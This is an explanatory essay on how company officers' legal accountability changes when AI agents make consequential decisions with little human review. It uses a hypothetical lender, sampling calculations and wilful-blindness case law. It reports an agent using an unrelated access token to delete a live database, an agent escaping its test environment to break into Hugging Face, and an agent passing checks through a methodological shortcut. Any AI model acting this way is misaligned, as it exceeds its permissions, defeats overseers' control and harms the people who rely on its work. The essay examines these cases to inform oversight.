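# Officer accountability when AI agents take consequential decisions with little human involvement

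## Delegated decisions, company officers and the claim of a widening gap

A company acts through people. Its employees read loan applications, assess insurance claims and interview job applicants. Its officers, the senior executives who run all or part of the company, answer for how employees do that work. An officer may be a chief executive, a chief risk officer or a general counsel (the company's top lawyer). The laws of most countries allow claims against officers who badly neglect their jobs. These rules developed when people made most decisions.

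Companies have begun to hand some decisions to AI agents. The ones that matter for the law are consequential decisions, which have legal, financial, safety or similarly serious effects on a person or a company. As agents take over more of them, fewer people inside the company see each one, but an officer is still in charge. One prediction is that officers will increasingly have to answer for things they could not have known. Another is that they will answer for less, because much of the law depends on what they knew.

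### From scoring software to agents

Every day, 4,000 borrowers who have fallen ill, lost work or otherwise run short of money ask a hypothetical lender for hardship relief, such as a pause in repayments or smaller instalments. Forty members of staff decide these requests, about 100 each, and report through their managers to a chief risk officer. The lender then brings in an AI agent that decides all 4,000. Staff check 40 of its decisions a day, and no one looks at the other 3,960.

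Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), points out that rules-based systems and models built for a single task have long supported fraud detection, credit scoring and underwriting, and that many of them behaved predictably once in use. At the lender, such a program might turn a borrower's income and arrears into a score and leave the rest of the work to staff. An agent does the rest as well. It could read the borrower's email, notice that a payslip is missing and ask for it, look up the account history, choose between a pause and smaller instalments, change the repayment schedule in the lender's systems and write to the borrower with the result.

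An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or other software towards a goal, without a person approving each step. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a joint paper by the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), defines the term in much the same way. An agent uses the information it finds to plan and carry out a task of several steps. The ability to look things up is not enough, since many AI assistants can search the web. The regulators also do not limit the term to systems built on large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots.

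Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven regulatory and industry frameworks in *Mind the Gap* and found that their definitions still differ. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents. Mills adds that the label now also covers older rules-based workflows with little autonomy, so an outsider can learn little about who decides what from a company's statement that it "uses agents".

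An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design choice. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, and a crude one can run unattended on a simple task. The paper sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Mills applies these five roles to finance but changes the consultant's. In the original, the consultant gives feedback to an agent that plans and does the work, whereas in Mills's table for firms the AI recommends and the human decides.

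An officer's position depends most on the role a person plays in the decision. If the lender's software only advises, a caseworker reads its recommendation, may disagree, and decides the request. If the agent prepares the whole outcome, including the letter, and the caseworker presses a button to put it into effect, the caseworker still sees every decision, but possibly not much of what went into it. In the arrangement the lender adopts, the agent acts within limits that people set in advance. The borrower receives a new repayment schedule or a refusal before anyone at the lender has looked at the case, and in 99 cases out of 100 nobody looks at it later either.

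A human touchpoint is a point in a process where a person sees, approves, checks or corrects a decision. The lender used to have at least 4,000 of them a day and now has 40. Introducing AI does not always reduce the number of touchpoints. Mills distinguishes autonomy from automation, and notes that where a computer already assessed loan applications automatically, replacing it with AI does not change the human role. The word "agent" also does not imply that a system works without human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

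### Who answers for a company's decisions

A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Its shareholders normally elect the directors, who sit on the board and supervise the officers. These roles can overlap, and a chief executive usually sits on the board. An AI agent holds none of these roles. In law, an "agent" is someone with authority to act for another, and Petrin (2026) explains in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that, for the purpose of making a company liable, the law generally reserves that status for humans and legal entities. The law treats a computer program as an instrument through which someone acts.

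When the lender wrongly refuses relief, a borrower or regulator will therefore usually take action against the lender. According to Petrin, courts traditionally look for a wrong committed by a human and attribute it to the company. In Canada and the UK, a wrong by someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" becomes the company's own wrong, while a wrong by an ordinary employee makes the company vicariously liable, meaning liable for someone else's wrong. Strict liability is the exception because it requires no fault. US courts have sometimes gone further and combined the acts or knowledge of several employees, so that a company can be at fault even if no single person was.

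So far, AI has not stopped courts from holding companies liable. In a case Petrin discusses, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot gave a customer, treating the chatbot's output as the airline's. The claim was against the company, and no executive had to explain what they had known about the chatbot.

Personal liability puts an officer's own money, career or freedom at risk, but it does not follow automatically from the company's liability. Someone has to show that the officer broke a duty they personally owed. Officers owe many such duties, and Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, stresses in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that companies, directors and officers all have "onerous" statutory responsibilities. A regulator may enforce some of these duties directly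 against the officer, and an injured outsider can occasionally sue an officer who took part in the wrong.

However, officers owe most of their duties to the company, not to its customers. If the chief risk officer neglects those duties, the company is the injured party and owns the claim. The board normally decides whether the company sues, and directors may be reluctant to sue a colleague, let alone themselves. A shareholder can instead bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

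At the lender, the agent might wrongly refuse relief to several thousand borrowers, leading a regulator to fine the lender and make it pay compensation. A shareholder might then bring a derivative suit against the chief risk officer, alleging that poor oversight caused the loss and asking the court to make the officer repay it. The borrowers would gain nothing from this suit. Petrin describes such claims as a way for harm to outsiders to become legal risk for the people at the top. The extent of that risk depends on the rule the court applies. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, a suit over failed oversight requires proof of bad faith, roughly that the officer knowingly failed to do the job.

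### Four steps to a widening gap

Officers have an oversight duty, which is a duty to set up ways of learning about serious risks and to act on what they learn. The case for thinking that AI agents make this duty harder to meet, without making it any lighter, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies give agents more consequential decisions, with fewer human touchpoints.
2. Officers learn about operations largely through those touchpoints, so they will know less.
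3. The law does not reduce their responsibility to match.
4. So the gap widens between what one can expect an officer to know and what the law holds the officer responsible for.

Premise 1 is a forecast about companies. Mills expects people in financial firms to move from making each decision to monitoring outcomes and stepping in when a system leaves its agreed limits. He thinks many firms could be much further along by 2030. He expects routine, reversible actions to be the most likely to run from start to finish without a person, while complex complaints and suspected fraud will more often keep human approval. Hardship requests fit this division badly because they are routine only for the lender. The DRCF reported in March 2026 that most agents in use worked under close supervision and handled only a few steps, so the premise describes a trend more than current practice.

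Premise 2 is about how the officer learns of problems. Before the agent, the chief risk officer relied on 40 people to read 4,000 files a day, about a hundred each. If refusals to borrowers on sick pay started to look wrong, some of those readers would mention it to a manager, and the officer would hear of it second or third hand, in a meeting or a monthly report. The agent has replaced most of those readers.

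*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) describes a related change at board level. Public companies increasingly use AI to monitor compliance, spot anomalies and filter internal complaints, so software helps select which risks the board hears about. An officer could lose knowledge in both ways at once if fewer people look at the decisions and software sorts what those people report. The word "largely" matters in this premise, because an officer with other reliable sources would lose less.

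Premise 3 concerns the law, and it is easy to overstate because people who call responsibility unchanged are often talking about different responsibilities. The DRCF writes that autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance", which covers the lender but does not settle the chief risk officer's own position. Mills comes closer to addressing that position. UK financial regulation makes named senior managers personally accountable for their areas, and no firm that took part in his review argued for changing that model. Where people only monitor an agent, he expects accountability to remain clear but become harder to exercise. Matera holds that AI does not change the Delaware standard, only how directors and officers show their good faith. But an unchanged standard can still produce different results, because if it depends on what the officer knew, an officer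 who knows less may meet it more easily.

The conclusion in step 4 is about an officer who does not know that something is wrong, which differs from the "potential gap" that Mills warns of. His gap is between what AI-driven decisions lead to and the regulator's ability to identify who was in fact responsible, or the responsible person's ability to exercise meaningful control. An officer can have control without knowledge, or the reverse. The chief risk officer might know that the agent is refusing the wrong people but be unable to correct it before tomorrow's 4,000 decisions, or might have a switch that stops it at once but no idea that anything is wrong.

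### The rival prediction

The rival view accepts the first two premises but rejects the third wherever liability depends on knowledge, because less knowledge then means less liability. Matera argues that under Delaware law a board cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appears, and that holding it liable anyway would turn a rule about bad faith into a rule about carelessness. Petrin argues more broadly that AI may cause harm without any person or company having the knowledge or intent that a rule requires, in which case the rule cannot apply. He thinks this difficulty partly affects rules about carelessness too, since it is harder to show that managers breached their duties when the harm was hard to foresee.

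Suppose the lender's process starts to refuse relief to borrowers who live on several part-time jobs. When the 40 staff make the decisions, a caseworker notices and tells a manager. The manager emails the chief risk officer, who does nothing, and the email is evidence that the officer was told. When the agent makes the decisions, perhaps nobody notices, so there is no email. The borrowers suffer the same harm, but the chief risk officer has a better defence. On this view, the officer's knowledge and responsibility shrink together, so the gap in step 4 need not widen. The problem is instead that no individual answers for the harm.

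Petrin thinks that cases in which neither a human nor a company is accountable are possible but likely rare, because one can generally trace the harm to some corporate failure in designing, testing, choosing, deploying or supervising the system. He allows for two exceptions: harm that nobody could have foreseen despite reasonable care, and offences that require a specific intent or knowledge that nobody had. His estimate covers people and companies together, so a lender that compensates every borrower while its chief risk officer faces no consequences would not count as a gap in his sense.

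Whether that outcome is good enough depends on what personal liability is for. Mills sees it as a way to restrain firms that might otherwise treat fines as a cost of growth. Petrin expects that AI may in the long run push the law towards holding the company itself to account, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal role, and he considers this the most appropriate approach.

The two predictions can both be right, about different rules. A rule that requires proof of what the officer knew supports the rival prediction, while a rule that asks for reasonable care, or for no fault at all, supports the four-step argument more strongly. The lender's case is more complicated because somebody decided that checking 40 decisions out of 4,000 was enough. If that was the chief risk officer, the officer partly caused their own ignorance.

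## What human touchpoints tell an officer, and what is lost when they go

The daily check of 40 decisions is only one way the chief risk officer can learn of the agent's mistakes. The lender has others, including some it never planned, and each reveals different things.

### What each kind of touchpoint sends upward

If caseworkers approve every decision before it takes effect, the officer mostly receives counts of how many decisions the agent proposed and how many the staff overturned. A jump in the overturned share from 5% to 12% is useful to know. A share near zero is hard to interpret, because the agent may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking its decisions. The record of an approval may hold little more than a name and a time. For *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of coding agents at a financial technology start-up, the researchers had to go beyond the records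 and ask two engineers privately whether they read every line the agents changed.

If the agent makes 4,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, or about one every seven seconds, someone monitoring it live can't read each file and can only watch the totals. The officer will hear if refusals double overnight, but not about a fault that has been there since the first day, because it causes no change in the totals.

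*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents. It divides oversight into auditing after the work, monitoring during it and "steering" before it starts, which means setting the agent's instructions, limits and permissions. Steering gives the chief risk officer some control over decisions that nobody will see, but no information about how they turned out. Passi and Singh argue that people can step in effectively only if they know what the system can and cannot do, can observe what it is doing and can control it. In the products they studied, builders tended to give people ways to step in but neglected to help them understand and observe the system, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

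The lender's agent might also pass difficult requests to staff. The officer learns from this exception handling which cases the agent, or a rule written in advance, picked out as difficult. A mistake the agent makes with confidence never enters the queue. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar arrangement in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, with AI flagging likely payment errors for staff to review. Even when the simulated AI flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, against 27 if they also did ordinary reviews of the rest. The difference arose because the AI could not detect some types of error, which only ordinary review could find. The counts depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the same limitation applies to any queue that software fills.

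Complaints come from outside the company, so they can reveal problems that everyone inside has missed. But they come late, and only from people who suspect that something is wrong. A sick borrower who receives a polite refusal may not know that the law entitled them to anything better.

An officer can also learn of problems through staff talk, such as a caseworker's remark to a manager about odd refusals of people on sick pay. Such talk can reveal a problem that no report tracks, because nobody has to decide beforehand to look for it. Staff also have a personal reason to raise a doubt. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that a human operator knows a bad decision could damage their own future, while an AI system has no career or professional standing to lose. He concedes that this pressure is often weak and not always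 fair. It can also persuade staff to keep quiet. Still, when the lender replaces its caseworkers, it loses this source of information without anyone choosing to remove it, because it was never in the process diagram.

### What a sample of 40 can miss

A random sample is the best of these sources for estimating how often the agent errs across all its decisions, including those nobody queries. It works well for common mistakes. If the agent handled one request in 20 unlawfully, reviewers would see about two such cases a day, and the officer could know within the week.

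Suppose instead that one request in 500 is of a type the agent always handles unlawfully. The 40 caseworkers together used to see eight of these requests a day, or about one each per week. The agent now makes eight unlawful decisions a day, and the reviewers see a random 40 of the day's 4,000 decisions.

The chance that any one sampled decision is lawful is 499 in 500, or 0.998. Ten working days produce 400 sampled decisions, and the chance that all of them are lawful is 0.998 multiplied by itself 400 times:

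0.998^400 ≈ 0.45

So there is about a 45% chance that the reviewers meet no unlawful decision in two working weeks, during which the agent makes 80 of them. If the reviewers recognise only half of those they see, the chance that a sampled decision is both unlawful and recognised falls to one in 1,000, and the chance of catching nothing rises:

0.999^400 ≈ 0.67

These calculations assume that the sample is random, that the problem stays at one in 500, that each check is independent and that no complaint or remark reaches the officer first. They also count finding one bad decision as success, although one can look like an isolated error. If it takes two to suggest a pattern, even perfect reviewers have about a 19% chance of finding two or more in the ten days.

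Under the old arrangement, the problem could be caught even if each person paid far less attention. Caseworkers would have handled 80 such files in the same period. If they had only a 5% chance of noticing that a given file needed different treatment, the chance of missing all 80 would be 0.95^80, or under 2%. However, it matters more here that the caseworkers' errors are independent. Forty people who learned the same wrong rule from the same manual will all miss the same thing, so their number makes no difference.

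The lender could improve its odds with little extra work. Checking 150 decisions a day instead of 40 would cut the 45% to about 5%, and one and a half caseworkers used to handle that many files. A better-chosen sample would also help. If the agent refuses 1,000 requests a day and every unlawful decision is a refusal, drawing all 40 checks from the refusals cuts the figure to about 4%. But someone must first have guessed that the unlawful decisions are refusals, and the other 3,000 decisions go unchecked.

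### How far people have already stepped back

The lender's drop from 4,000 touchpoints to 40 is hypothetical. The best measurements of real human involvement come from software engineering, where companies adopted agents first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of the difference may reflect which users keep using the product rather than growing trust.

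Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, which suggests that fewer touchpoints need not mean worse work.

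The default has since changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since 14 August new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated check reviews each action instead of the user. Users who want this touchpoint now have to turn it back on. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other apps on those plans.

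There is less evidence from outside programming. In February Anthropic also examined almost a million actions that customers' software had taken through its models, nearly half of them in software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. That figure is probably too high, because Claude did the classifying and sometimes misclassified actions as involving a person. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and the company's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which the lender's agent would do 4,000 times a day.

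*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent could count as closely supervised by this measure and still decide a whole case without human involvement, because a hardship request might take only five steps from reading the borrower's email to sending the reply.

Some evidence goes against the premise that human touchpoints are disappearing. Programmers often submit a change for review before merging it into a shared program. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects merged, on average, 34.5% of agents' changes and 30.5% of people's changes without any human review, and that the unreviewed share has been declining. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared reviewed changes within the same projects and found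 that a human took part in 42% of reviews of agents' work and 47% of reviews of people's work, while software alone handled the rest.

Those shares are close, but the kind of review differs. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on people's changes. According to the study, someone may also inspect a change without leaving a comment, so the records understate human attention by an unknown amount.

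Programmers seem to be giving up approval of individual steps faster than review of finished work, which matters more to an officer. But if the total amount of work grows, more of it can go unreviewed even when the share reviewed stays the same. Anthropic, in an analysis of Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to credit or insurance, because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, and there is no such test for a hardship decision.

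### Whether reviewers notice errors

A touchpoint informs an officer only if the person there notices what is wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments run at the Wharton School with 1,372 participants. In the first, 359 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About a third worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

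In experiments by Shaw and Nave, people working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. Those who consulted it followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Time pressure in the second experiment, and payment for correct answers with immediate feedback in the third, changed the scores, but the pattern remained.

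Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, although about half its answers were wrong. This may be the more worrying result for an officer, because a reviewer who is sure of a wrong answer signs off without asking the questions that might have alerted colleagues. However, the participants were solving puzzles and had not been asked to check anyone else's work, so the 79.8% does not estimate how often a trained reviewer would miss an error.

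*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and missed omissions about as often as false statements.

Anthropic reports a lower rate from a test with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced one routine permission request, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a company's staff would be, but that doesn't as easily explain why the rate fell over a session.

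The table puts these rates into the lender's sum, with 40 random checks a day and eight unlawful decisions a day.

| Share of unlawful decisions that reviewers recognise | Chance of catching none in ten working days | Working days until a 95% chance of catching at least one | Unlawful decisions made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 38 | about 300 |
| Half | 67% | 75 | 600 |
| A quarter | 82% | 150 | 1,200 |
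| 13.6% | 90% | 276 | about 2,200 |

At the rate in the last row, the lender could go a full working year without a reviewer catching anything. Nobody measured these rates on hardship requests, and a reviewer with a day to read 40 files should do better than a programmer interrupted for the fiftieth time. What people review also matters. Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. An officer may learn more from reviewing a few proposals that people might dispute than from thousands of routine approvals.

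An officer also cannot tell from an agent's accuracy alone how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Recognition rates may also fall over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep the skill to judge a task by doing it, and that reviewers stop doing it once the AI takes over. The lender's first reviewers would probably be former caseworkers who had decided thousands of requests themselves, but their successors may never have decided any. The article supports this mainly with argument, but the lender could take the modest precaution of having reviewers regularly decide some cases before they see the agent's answer.

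### Practitioners' fears and the PocketOS deletion

People who manage these systems inside companies also worry about losing sight and control of them. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten practitioners and domain experts and a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. The interviewees feared chains in which a company's agent deals with a supplier's agent, which then reaches systems that nobody authorised. They also feared agents that inherit every permission held by the employee who set them up. Some companies had let staff create thousands of agents with no record of what existed or who owned it, and practitioners said it was difficult to have a person oversee every agent and its decisions. Elsayed and Jones both work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so benefits from such fears. Ten interviews also cannot establish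 how common these problems are.

In April 2026, one of the harms on their list, the irreversible deletion of a database, very nearly happened to PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running an Anthropic model, hit a problem with its login credentials during a routine task in a test environment. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, apparently guessing that this would affect only the test environment, but the volume held the live customer database. To carry out the deletion, the agent looked for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage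 web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete data.

The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody expected it. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of bookings for the customers at their counters. Crane believed the backups were gone too and restored a three-month-old copy.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay there. It also recovered the data from its own systems, which Crane confirmed in a 27 April message reproduced by Tom's Hardware (2026).

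The safeguard existed, but only on the route a person would normally take. A company that moves a task from staff to an agent can lose such protection without anyone deciding to give it up. For example, the lender's old software might have warned caseworkers before they refused a borrower whose file mentioned serious illness. An agent that writes directly to the database would not trigger that warning.

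Crane's lack of knowledge was partly avoidable. By his own account, Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. He did not know what the token allowed, and Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make this obvious. Someone could have found out both things before the agent started work. An approval step would have shown the deletion to a person who knew that nobody had asked for it, although the 13.6% in Anthropic's test is a reason not to count on that person paying attention.

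PocketOS was lucky in that its founder knew within minutes that the database was missing, because the business could not run without it. A lender making eight wrongful refusals a day can keep running, so its officers may not find out as quickly.

### Fuller records, if someone reads them

There is a good argument that agents could leave officers better informed. The only record of a caseworker's reasons for a refusal may be a line in the file and the caseworker's memory. A well-built agent can record every document it opens, every system it uses and every change it makes, for all 4,000 requests. The chief risk officer could then check every request, rather than a sample, on any question the records can answer. Suppose that in ten days the agent wrongly refuses all 80 borrowers who are on sick leave from two employers, and refuses a quarter of everyone else. Anyone who sorts the refusals by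 type of employment will see the pattern at once. Forty caseworkers with different habits and patchy notes would not have produced such a clear pattern.

Investigators have already used records of this kind to reconstruct complicated events. DeBardeleben recounts how an agent under test at OpenAI in July 2026 escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions over several days. Few investigations of human staff could match that detail. But Hugging Face did this after the break-in, when everyone knew there was something to look for.

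Reading the records on an ordinary day is harder. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents worked together to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and left a log of 7,230 words. If each hardship request left a log that long, the lender would add about 29 million words to its logs each day.

A summary of results is shorter but can hide a bad method. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to measure how a group of fruit flies moved when a light went on and off, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the figures fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went back over the agent's steps. A lending agent could similarly refuse about the right number of people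 for the wrong reasons, and a monthly report of refusal rates would look normal.

Asking an agent to explain itself is a poor substitute for reading its record. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote a fluent list of the rules it had broken, which Crane presented as a confession. Passi and Singh warn that explanations written after the event can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The deletion command is much better evidence of what happened.

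In the survey by Elsayed and Jones, 76.1% of executives rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical for trusting an agent's decisions, but the results do not show how many of them have anyone reading the trails. Whether an unread log counts as notice to an officer is a legal question. In practice, the chief risk officer could know more than before if a few of the 40 caseworkers stayed on to search the logs, provided they had enough experience of hardship cases to recognise a strange refusal and enough standing for a manager to listen to them.

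## Knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

Suppose the lender's agent is wrongly refusing the eight borrowers a day who are on sick leave from two employers, and the chief risk officer says, "I didn't know." That could be true of an officer who had no way of finding out, one who never opened the right report, or one who made sure that no report existed. Lawyers have separate names for these situations. The table lists states of knowledge from most to least awareness.

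| State | Meaning | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The officer is aware of the fact | A manager has told the officer which borrowers the agent wrongly refuses |
| Wilful blindness | The officer thinks the fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it | The officer expects a planned check to find wrongful refusals, and cancels it |
| Recklessness, or conscious disregard | The officer knows of a serious, unjustified risk and carries on | The officer hears that nobody tested the agent on people with two jobs, and leaves it running |
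| Constructive knowledge | The officer does not know, but a reasonably diligent person would have found out | The officer never reads the monthly report that shows the pattern |
| Innocent ignorance | The officer does not know, and reasonable diligence would not have helped | The agent made its first wrongful refusals this morning |

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, defines several of these concepts precisely. Under the Code, a person knows that a circumstance exists if they are aware of it, and knows that their conduct will cause a result if they are aware that the result is practically certain. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A negligent person should be aware of such a risk but isn't. Both recklessness and negligence require a gross lapse.

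Proof of a higher mental state also satisfies a rule that requires only a lower one. Ignorance is a defence mainly when it rules out the mental state that the offence requires. It can therefore defeat a charge of knowing wrongdoing, but an officer charged with negligence also has to show why not knowing was excusable.

Whatever a person actually thought, the law imputes constructive knowledge to them if they failed to learn what a reasonably diligent person would have learned (*Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee et al. v. Sulyma*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2020). Constructive knowledge is easier to prove than negligence under the Code because the lapse need not be gross. Much therefore depends on how far down the table a rule goes, and Delaware's bad-faith test generally goes no further than the third row.

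### The deep fryer case

The main American test for wilful blindness comes from the Supreme Court case *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, reproduced by FindLaw). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything except its cosmetic features and supplied the copies to an American company for resale. SEB had a US patent on the fryer. Pentalpha was liable for inducing its customers to infringe the patent only if it knew they were infringing, and there was no direct evidence that it knew of the patent before April 1998.

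There was good evidence of how it had stayed ignorant. Pentalpha had copied a fryer made for sale outside the United States, and its chief executive knew that such products usually carry no US patent markings. The company then hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him that its design was a copy, and he found nothing. The Court could see no motive for keeping this from him except to prepare a claim of deniability. It upheld the verdict against Pentalpha and held that wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge if the defendant meets two conditions:

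1. The defendant personally believes that the fact very probably exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The Supreme Court thought this too weak, since a known risk may be quite improbable and a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant.

The *Model Penal Code* treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. Unlike *Global-Tech*, it requires no deliberate step to avoid learning the fact. The two conditions in *Global-Tech* include no exception for sincere belief, and Justice Kennedy objected in his dissent that a person can see a high probability of infringement, conclude that there is none, and so not know of any. An officer who suspects a fault but sincerely accepts the vendor's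 assurances would have a better defence under the Code than under *Global-Tech*.

Kennedy also doubted that wilful blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge, and suggested that the blame may depend on the person's reasons. He gave the example of a defence lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying in the witness box. His eight colleagues were not persuaded. Because the case was about patents, a court hearing a claim against a company officer could adopt the test but would not have to.

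### Four versions of the lender's fault

In the first version, the officer reads in a monthly report that the agent is wrongly refusing people on sick leave from two employers, and so has actual knowledge. Real reports are seldom so direct. If the report shows only that refusals of people on sick pay have risen from 25% to 31%, the officer knows a figure that could have an innocent explanation. A claimant's lawyer would argue that the officer knew of a serious risk and was reckless in doing nothing, while the officer's lawyer would argue that a six-point rise is no warning of unlawful refusals.

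In the second version, the clear report sits in a dashboard that the officer never opens. The facts of *Sulyma* were similar. Sulyma worked at Intel from 2010 to 2012 and later sued the administrators of its retirement plans for investing too heavily in hedge funds and other alternative assets. The law gave him six years to sue, but only three from the date he had "actual knowledge" of the breach. The administrators had emailed him about disclosures on a website, and their records showed that he visited the site repeatedly. He testified that he did not remember reviewing the disclosures and had not known that his money was in hedge funds. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a person does not necessarily have actual knowledge of the contents of a document they received but did not read.

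On that reasoning, the chief risk officer lacks actual knowledge but probably has constructive knowledge, because reading the dashboard is part of the job. The officer could still dispute constructive knowledge on grounds of timing or volume. The Court accepted that even a diligent reader would not know a disclosure's contents the moment it arrived. The US government had also pointed out that its Labor Department receives many reports from pension plans each year and would struggle to sue in time if the law assumed it knew everything in them. An officer who gets hundreds of alerts a week could make a similar argument.

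The dashboard may record who opened which page. The Court mentioned such viewing records, and anything the person did in response, as ways to prove actual knowledge. It also left open an argument from wilful blindness, which might apply to an officer who stopped opening the dashboard after a colleague warned that the refusals looked bad. Lawyers could disagree about whether merely not looking is a deliberate step. *Global-Tech* quotes a federal appeals court that counted an intentional failure to investigate as one, but the Supreme Court criticised a test that required no "active efforts" to avoid knowing.

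In the third version, there is no report, but the agent's logs record every refusal and the borrower's employment. The officer does not know of the fault. Whether the officer should have known depends on what a reasonable lender does with its logs. Sorting the refusals by type of employment is one of hundreds of possible checks, and someone has to think of it. If similar lenders routinely ran this check, a court could well find constructive knowledge. If they did not, and the lender had a sound sampling process and no complaints, innocent ignorance is more likely. That defence will get weaker as searching the logs becomes easier.

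A claimant might try to avoid this argument by saying that whatever is in the agent's logs counts as known. For human agents, the law has rules of imputation, which determine when a principal (the person or company an agent acts for) is deemed to know what the agent knows (DeMott, 2003, *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*). If a caseworker had noticed the wrongful refusals, these rules might have treated the lender as knowing about them. They do not obviously extend to software, and Petrin sees no sign yet that courts or legislatures will treat AI systems as agents in this legal sense. Without such a change, the logs are more like paper files. Nobody knows what is in them until someone reads them, but a claimant can later use them to prove what a search would have found.

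The law would not normally impute caseworkers' knowledge to the chief risk officer. Caseworkers act for the lender, so what they know, separately or pooled, counts as the lender's knowledge, but the officer is a separate person who may have heard nothing. A lender that replaces caseworkers with software may therefore reduce what the law treats it as knowing, as well as what its officers hear.

In the fourth version, the vendor offers a weekly breakdown of refusals according to borrowers' circumstances, and the officer chooses a design without it. How to classify the officer's state of mind depends on what they believed when they made that choice. If a trial had wrongly refused most borrowers with two jobs, and the officer dropped the breakdown to avoid seeing more such results, this is probably wilful blindness. It resembles Pentalpha's decision to keep its lawyer uninformed. If the officer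 knew only that nobody had tested the agent on such borrowers, recklessness is the better description. An officer who dropped the breakdown to save money and had no particular worry has constructive knowledge at most.

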